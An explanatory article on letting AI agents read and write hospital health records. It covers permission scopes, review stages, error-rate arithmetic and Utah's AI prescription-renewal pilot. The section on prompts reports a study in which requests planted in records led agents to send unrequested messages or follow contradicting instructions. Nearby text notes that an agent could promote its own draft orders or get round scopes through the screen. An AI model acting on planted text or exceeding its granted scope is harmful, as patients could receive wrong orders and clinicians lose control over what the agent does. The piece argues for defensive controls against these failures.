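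An agent that sent orders to the wrong patient and never noticed would have a retract-and-reorder rate of zero. The standard search also excludes computer-generated orders, so if a hospital let an agent place orders directly, the hospital's figures would include none of the agent's wrong-patient orders.

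## How should a hospital move from reading to writing?

Some wrong orders get past both clinicians and software, so a hospital has to decide which orders an agent may prepare or place. The cautious route has four stages, from read-only access to unsupervised orders of a few defined kinds. Software permissions can enforce most of these limits and work better than instructions in the agent's prompt. The advice to put all reading before any writing is harder to defend, because a wrong summary can do more damage than a wrong blood pressure entry. As of late 2026, ChatGPT's link to Epic's EHR is read-only, while Utah is testing an AI that renews prescriptions, at first with a doctor approving each one.

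### Four stages

| Stage | What the agent may do | When a person checks |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Search the record and answer questions | When using the answer |
| Draft orders | Prepare orders that have no effect until a clinician signs them | Before each order takes effect |
| Narrow writes | Carry out a few kinds of entry or order | Soon after each one |
| Unsupervised writes | Carry out defined kinds of order | On a sample, or when the agent asks for help |

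An agent can be at different stages for different tasks. A hospital might let it record blood pressures directly but, for years, allow it only to draft potassium orders.

The largest step is from letting the agent draft orders to letting it place a narrow range of them itself, because a wrong order can then reach the patient before anyone has looked at it. A reviewer who checks orders the next day can still cancel an unnecessary blood test planned for next week, but she can't undo a dose of potassium that a nurse gave overnight.

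### How software holds an agent to its stage

SMART on FHIR is a standard for signing apps in to a record server and limiting what they can do there. The agent receives an access token, which works like a pass, with a list of permissions called scopes. Each scope names a type of resource and the operations the agent may perform on it: create (c), read (r), update (u), delete (d) or search (s). For example:

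- `user/Observation.rs` lets the agent read and search the lab results and vital signs that the signed-in user may see.
- `user/MedicationRequest.c` lets it create drug orders on that user's behalf.

The server checks the token each time the agent sends a request. If the agent has only the scope for observations and tries to order potassium, the server should refuse the order, whatever led to it. An agent that works overnight with nobody signed in needs a "system" scope instead. That scope isn't tied to any one clinician's access, so the hospital has to set its limits separately.

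A create scope lets an agent create live orders as well as drafts, so the hospital also needs a rule, on the server or in a gateway in front of it, that accepts the agent's orders only if their status is "draft". FHIR orders also have an "intent" field, where "proposal" marks a suggestion that doesn't authorize anyone to act and "order" marks an authorization. When a clinician accepts a proposal, under FHIR the software should create a new order that refers back to it. The record then holds both the agent's 30 mEq and the dose the clinician signed, so the hospital can easily count how often clinicians change the agent's drafts.

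An agent that drafts orders shouldn't have permission to update them, because it could change its own draft to "active". The "draft" label protects the patient only if the software that pharmacists and nurses use treats drafts as inactive, so a hospital should test that before it lets an agent create any.

Scopes are also too coarse to restrict an agent to specific kinds of writes. Blood pressures and lab results are both Observations, so permission to record one may allow the agent to record the other. SMART lets a hospital narrow a scope by category, but not every server supports this. No standard scope limits a dose. If a hospital wants to let the agent order only oral potassium, up to 40 mEq, for patients with a low potassium result from the past day, it has to write that rule into its own software.

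### Why a prompt is not enough

A hospital could also tell the agent in its prompt to do only what the user asks. Lia and Roy Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, tested how well agents follow such an instruction. They ran 16 models in AppWorld, the simulation of everyday apps used in the ACCORD experiments, with a prompt to do only what the user explicitly asked for. In one version of the tasks, they planted a request in a record the agent was likely to read, and fulfilling that request required an app the task didn't need.

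Agents wrote to such an app in 23.9% of runs, compared with 0.5% without planted text. Most of these writes were emails or texts to the person who made the request. Nothing in the simulation blocked them, and about 97% went through.

The same prompt told the agents that they had full access to the user's accounts and must never ask for confirmation, so a better prompt might have lowered the rate. The apps also weren't medical. But the planted text affected even the strongest models. Claude Fable 5.1, an Anthropic model from 2026, completed 96.6% of tasks without the planted text and 53.2% with it.

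Medical records contain many requests to their readers. In a discharge letter, for example, a hospital doctor may ask the family doctor to repeat a blood test or arrange a scan. An agent asked only to summarise the letter could act on that request. If the agent's token has no create scope, the server will reject the order however the prompt is worded.

Permissions don't help when the agent writes in the right place but takes the content from the wrong person. Lia and Roy Dipta also planted messages in which a friend, relative or colleague contradicted the user, such as by suggesting a different password from the one the user chose. Agents followed these messages in 43.1% of runs. In a hospital, the conflicting message might be an old note from another doctor that recommends a different dose. The agent has permission to order the drug, so only checking the order against the user's instruction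 would catch the mistake.

### From a failure rate to wrong orders

The number of wrong orders that take effect depends on how often the agent fails and how often reviewers miss the failure:

wrong orders that take effect = orders × failure rate × share of wrong orders that review misses

Claude Opus 4.8 failed 6.3% of MedAgentBench's tasks. Suppose that an agent gets the same share of its orders wrong, and that clinicians catch 80% of the errors before signing. (The 80% is only an assumption.) Then for 1,000 orders:

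1,000 × 0.063 × 0.20 = 12.6

About 13 wrong orders get past the reviewers. That number would rise to 31 if reviewers missed 49% of errors, as the medical students did without alerts, and fall to 2 if they missed 3%, as Ghafouri's combination of judges and rules did.

The same agent does more damage at a later stage, because review no longer comes before the order takes effect:

| How people review 1,000 orders | Wrong orders that take effect | Wrong orders found afterwards |
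|---|---|---|
| A clinician signs each order first | 13 | Depends on later checks |
| A clinician reviews each order afterwards | 63 | 50 |
| A clinician reviews a 10% sample afterwards | 63 | 5 |

Replacing signatures with later review therefore raises the number of wrong orders fivefold, even with the same agent. A failure rate that is acceptable for drafts can be much too high for orders that take effect immediately. To keep the number of wrong orders at 13, the agent could get only 1.3% of its orders wrong.

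The formula also treats all errors as equally easy to catch. Suppose 50 of the 63 wrong orders are obvious, like a dose of 300 mEq, and reviewers catch 95% of them. The other 13 look normal unless someone opens the lab results, and reviewers catch only 20% of those. About 13 wrong orders (2.5 obvious and 10.4 hidden) still get through, as before.

Now suppose a new model makes none of the obvious errors, and its failure rate falls from 6.3% to 1.3%. Reviewers still miss 10 wrong orders. A hospital that kept assuming its reviewers catch 80% of errors would have expected them to miss about 3. As agents improve, the errors that remain may be the ones people are worst at finding, so a hospital can't measure its reviewers' detection rate once and reuse the result.

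### What to measure instead of a benchmark score

The 6.3% in this example covers both queries and actions, so the failure rate on actions alone could be anywhere from 0% to 12.7%. It may also include correct answers in the wrong format and missing orders that no reviewer would see. A hospital's own rate may differ because its patients, codes, and mix of plain writes and conditional orders are different.

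A hospital can get better numbers from a trial in which the agent receives real instructions and prepares orders that nobody carries out. Clinicians place their own orders as usual, and reviewers compare the two sets. For each kind of order, the trial should measure how many of the agent's orders are wrong, how many necessary orders it leaves out, and how serious the mistakes are. Reviewers need to examine the disagreements because clinicians make mistakes too, and a mismatch alone doesn't show which side is wrong.

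The share of errors that reviewers miss is harder to measure because unnoticed errors go unreported. A hospital could have a second clinician recheck a random sample of signed drafts without knowing what the first one decided. It could also plant errors in test drafts for made-up patients, though clinicians who know they are being tested may read more carefully than usual.

An agent that gets all 250 of 250 orders right could still have a true failure rate as high as 1.2%, which is just within the 1.3% needed in the example above. (Statisticians estimate this limit as 3 divided by the number of orders.) After only 50 correct orders, the rate could be as high as about 6%. Each kind of order needs its own count, because 250 correct blood pressure entries are little evidence that the agent will handle potassium correctly. The count should also restart when the supplier changes the model or its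 rules.

### Utah's trial with real prescriptions

Utah is running a public trial of this kind. Since January 2026, patients there have been able to pay $4 to renew prescriptions through an AI made by Doctronic. The patient picks a drug from a list of about 190 and answers some questions. The AI checks for warning signs and drug interactions, then either sends the renewal to a pharmacy or refers the case to a clinician (Medical Economics, 2026).

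The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* allows the AI to renew existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days. It can't start a new drug, change a treatment or handle controlled substances. Doctronic has also excluded injectable drugs for now.

The plan follows the last three stages closely. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), physicians review the first 250 requests in each group of drugs before the prescription goes out and the next 1,000 afterwards. After that, the AI works on its own and calls a clinician only when its rules require one. Other accounts differ. Healthesystems, a pharmacy benefits company, gives the first threshold as 250 patients in total, and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* says that physicians will check only 10% of cases in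 the second phase. Physicians who check only 10% of cases would miss at least nine in ten of the AI's mistakes.

In August, the pilot was still in its first phase, with a doctor authorizing every renewal. Fierce Healthcare reports results from the first five months as percentages, which work out as follows:

| Result | Per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal | 720 |
| First physician agreed | 655 |
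| First physician wanted more information | 65 |
| AI did not recommend renewal | 280 |
| Physicians agreed | 193 |
| Physicians thought the AI was too cautious | 87 |

A second physician then reviewed the cases in which the first had wanted more information. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two approved the renewal. This seems to be the source of Doctronic's public claim that its AI agrees with doctors 97% of the time, but the first physician agreed only 91% of the time. This second review could only raise the agreement rate, because the second physician did not review renewals that the first had approved.

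The physicians also worked for Doctronic, and they judged each renewal from the information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about something important, they might not have known. Some drugs on the list, such as levothyroxine for the thyroid, require blood tests for safe use. Jaiswal and colleagues wrote in *JAMA Internal Medicine* that public materials don't show whether the AI can see lab results or doctors' notes, and that "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see" (quoted in Nonalgorithmic). The fee does pay partly for retrieving medical records, according to Medical Economics. In May, the state's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether to require the pilot to have access to patients' existing EHRs, and compared the benefits with what prescribers usually know when they renew a drug.

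Later figures, also relayed by Nonalgorithmic, cover January to September. The AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests. In 13 of the renewals that physicians reviewed, both reviewers disagreed with the AI and flagged a safety concern. That would be about 0.6% of all requests but more than 2% of those the AI completed, and it isn't clear which is the right comparison. The 2,317 requests are also too few to test each group of drugs separately, because at most nine groups could have reached 250 requests.

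One of Doctronic's founders told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, because its physicians had found many refusals too cautious. This could help patients who were wrongly refused. But the tuned system would also approve some renewals that the old one correctly held back, so the earlier results wouldn't show how safe the tuned system is.

About three months into the pilot, the state said it had received no reports of serious safety incidents. It also had no robust evidence of benefits yet. The Utah Medical Licensing Board learned of the pilot only after it had started, and in April called for its immediate suspension. The state refused and later set up a working group with the board. The state has since begun an independent review by ten volunteer clinicians.

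### Should queries come first?

MedAgentBench recommends beginning with retrieval. The measured gap between query and action success supports this, and a wrong answer is also easier to contain than a wrong order. A period of read-only use also shows whether the agent can find the right patient, code and latest result, as it must for most orders.

The best practical argument for the rule is that software can enforce it. A server can easily distinguish a request to read from a request to create an order, but it can't detect whether a doctor will use the answer to plan an operation or to fill in a form. Nobody has to judge how dangerous each task is, and a department in a hurry can't get around the limit by arguing for an exception.

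However, the best model of early 2025 probably made every plain write correctly, and the gap between query and action success has probably shrunk a lot in the leading models of 2026. A hospital also can't learn from read-only use, however long it lasts, whether an agent calculates doses correctly.

Risk also depends on what the task is for. A doctor who dictates a blood pressure can see the entry at once and correct it. But a surgeon may operate after reading an agent's summary that wrongly says the patient takes no blood thinners. That mistake could cause severe bleeding, even though the agent only had permission to read records.

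| Task | Read or write | What a mistake could do | Can someone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the note that mentions a stroke | Read | Waste a few minutes | Yes, by opening the note |
| Record a dictated blood pressure | Write | Mislead the next person who reads it | Usually, if the doctor sees the entry |
| Book a follow-up visit | Write | Bring the patient in on the wrong day | Until that day |
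| Summarise a chart before surgery | Read | Hide a blood thinner from the surgeon | Not once the operation has started |
| Order intravenous potassium | Write | Stop the patient's heart | Not once the patient has received it |

A hospital that allows all reading tasks before any writing tasks would allow the surgical summary long before the blood pressure entry. One that stages tasks by how much harm an error could do, and how easily it could be undone, would allow the blood pressure entry long before the summary. Both would leave the potassium order until late.

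Staging by consequence has weaknesses. Someone has to judge the consequences in advance, even though they vary from patient to patient. A blood pressure entry matters little at a routine check-up, but in intensive care a nurse may adjust a powerful drug because of it. Renewing a heart drug is safe for a patient with working kidneys but may be dangerous for one whose kidneys have failed since the last visit. A hospital that wants to save time also has a motive to rate tasks as harmless.

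An action is reversible only if someone notices the mistake in time. In *Agentic AI in Healthcare*, Roberts and Kowalczyk (2026) expect agents to be most useful in the near term for work such as referrals, follow-up and prior authorization, where an insurer must approve a treatment before paying for it. They favor these tasks partly because many of the steps are reversible. But they also describe a case in which an agent submits a request that nobody has reviewed, and a denial arrives a week later. The hospital can resubmit the request, but the patient has waited a week for treatment, or longer if nobody saw the denial.

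A hospital can combine the two approaches by using consequence and reversibility to decide which stage suits each task, and read and create permissions to enforce the decision. Dictated blood pressures could then start as narrow writes on an ordinary ward, with a quick check by the person who dictated them. Read-only access would not be enough to make a summary for a surgeon safe. Someone on the team should confirm the few facts that could change the operation, such as blood thinners and allergies, against the record.

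This takes more work than following a simple rule, because the hospital has to classify dozens of tasks and keep the list up to date. A small hospital without the staff to do that could reasonably start with low-risk queries as a shortcut, but it would still need to exclude the dangerous ones.

### What agents may do in late 2026

OpenAI's link between ChatGPT and Epic's EHR is at the first stage. Clinicians can ask, for instance, what has changed since a patient's last visit or which recent lab results need attention. OpenAI's *Using the Epic plugin with ChatGPT and Codex* states that the connection can't update records, place orders or message patients. Permissions enforce this by giving the link only read access, and only to the types of FHIR resource that the hospital has approved. Each clinician signs in with her own Epic account, and the link can't open a chart that she couldn't open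 herself. OpenAI tells hospitals to test the connection on synthetic records before using real ones.

OpenAI's launch partners for connecting health records to ChatGPT include HCA Healthcare, a large hospital chain, and UCSF, a university health system in San Francisco. OpenAI's *Healthcare organizations can now connect EHR and additional industry data to ChatGPT* (2026) reports that physicians rated 99.1% of responses safe, across 4,363 ratings and 27 kinds of use, which leaves about 39 ratings that weren't "safe". The figure doesn't show how often a response left something out.

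Epic's own tools do more than answer questions. Ergo Visit, announced in August, summarises the patient's record and guides the doctor through an outpatient visit. Ochsner Health in Louisiana was the first health system to use it, Hughes (2026) reports in *Epic targets outpatient visits with new AI tool*. Epic also sells an AI notetaker and an assistant for patients, and it is exploring agents for routine visits, according to Diaz (2026) in *Epic explores AI agents for routine visits*. In October, it introduced Connectors, which let its agents look up information and perform tasks in other companies' apps, as Landi (2026) reports in *Epic launches Connectors to link its AI tools with third-party apps*. An agent that can only read the medical record could therefore still make changes in other apps, so the hospital has to set limits in each connected app too.

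Outside agents should get a new route into Epic in 2027. Deans (2026), in *Epic plans incoming and outgoing AI-agent connections for 2027*, reports that the company plans to support the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect AI systems to data and tools, in both directions. At a conference in November, Epic's Antonia Papajani didn't say which month incoming connections would be released or which functions they would offer. If Epic offers only searches, an outside agent will stay at the first stage, however good it is at placing orders. Brendan Keeler, a consultant on the same panel, made a similar point, saying "MCP is just an API", meaning an ordinary interface between programs.

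Some agents avoid these interfaces and operate the EHR's screens as a person would. Landi (2026) reports in *CVS Health, Cigna and Abridge collaborating with OpenAI to test computer-use agents* that OpenAI is expanding such "computer-use" agents, and that companies including CVS Health and Cigna are applying them to referrals and prior authorizations. Keeler pointed out that software working through the screen can sometimes reach more of a workflow than an API allows. That reach makes the agents useful, but working through the screen also bypasses the limits that SMART scopes impose. An agent that signs in with a nurse's account can do whatever the nurse can do. A hospital that uses such an agent should give it its own account, with only the rights it needs. This would also let the hospital count the agent's errors separately from the nurse's.

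According to Roberts and Kowalczyk, a research agent called MIRA, studied in a 2026 paper in *Nature*, took patient histories, ordered and interpreted tests, and planned treatment in a simulated EHR. Its developers called for validation in real hospitals and a safety review before anyone uses such a system in practice.

### What the law covers, and who answers for a wrong order

US law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). To qualify, the software must meet four conditions:

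- It doesn't analyse medical images or signals.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record.
- It gives recommendations to a healthcare professional.
- It lets that professional review the reasons independently, so that she doesn't have to rely mainly on the software.

A draft potassium order could meet these conditions if the screen shows the level of 3.2 and the dosing rule next to the proposed 30 mEq. An agent that places the order itself can't rely on this exemption, because no professional has a recommendation to review. The exemption therefore stops applying at about the same point where wrong orders jump, between drafts and narrow writes. Software for purely administrative work, such as scheduling, has a separate exemption.

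The FDA updated its guidance on decision support in January 2026. Roberts and Kowalczyk note that most current rules still assume that an expert will weigh what the software produces. The FDA may not step in even when software falls outside the exemption. State and federal laws technically don't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), but Utah waived its requirements, and the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene. Bruce's *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (2026) reports that by October, Utah had pilots with three more companies, and two large health systems had signed on.

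Responsibility is also less clear when an agent makes the mistake. When a doctor wrongly renews a drug, the patient can complain to a medical board or make a claim against the doctor's insurance. Jaiswal and colleagues write that an automated renewal spreads responsibility among the developer, a physician who reviewed earlier requests, the state, the pharmacy and the patient who accepted the terms of service. Doctronic carries malpractice insurance, and the state's agreement preserves patients' legal remedies. But the terms of service cap damages and send disputes to individual arbitration, which could make those remedies hard to use.

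Roberts and Kowalczyk propose that hospitals govern the whole sequence of steps an agent takes, as well as its final answer. They wrote their article for the EHR Association, a trade group of EHR suppliers, in a joint series with physicians from HIMSS, a health technology society. A hospital should decide which tools an agent can use and which systems it can write to. Each action should have preconditions and a rule for when to call a person. For potassium, a precondition might be a result from the past day, and the agent might have to call a doctor if the patient has kidney disease.

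Writing also requires a fuller audit trail, because an agent works too fast for anyone to watch. EHRs already log who opened or changed which record and when. For an agent, the hospital would need to log the whole sequence: the instruction, the result the agent read, the rule it applied, the draft, the signature and the server's reply. If a patient received potassium by mistake, the usual log would show that the agent had prepared the order, but not whether it had read an old result or misapplied the dosing rule. The hospital would need to know which before letting the agent prepare another order.
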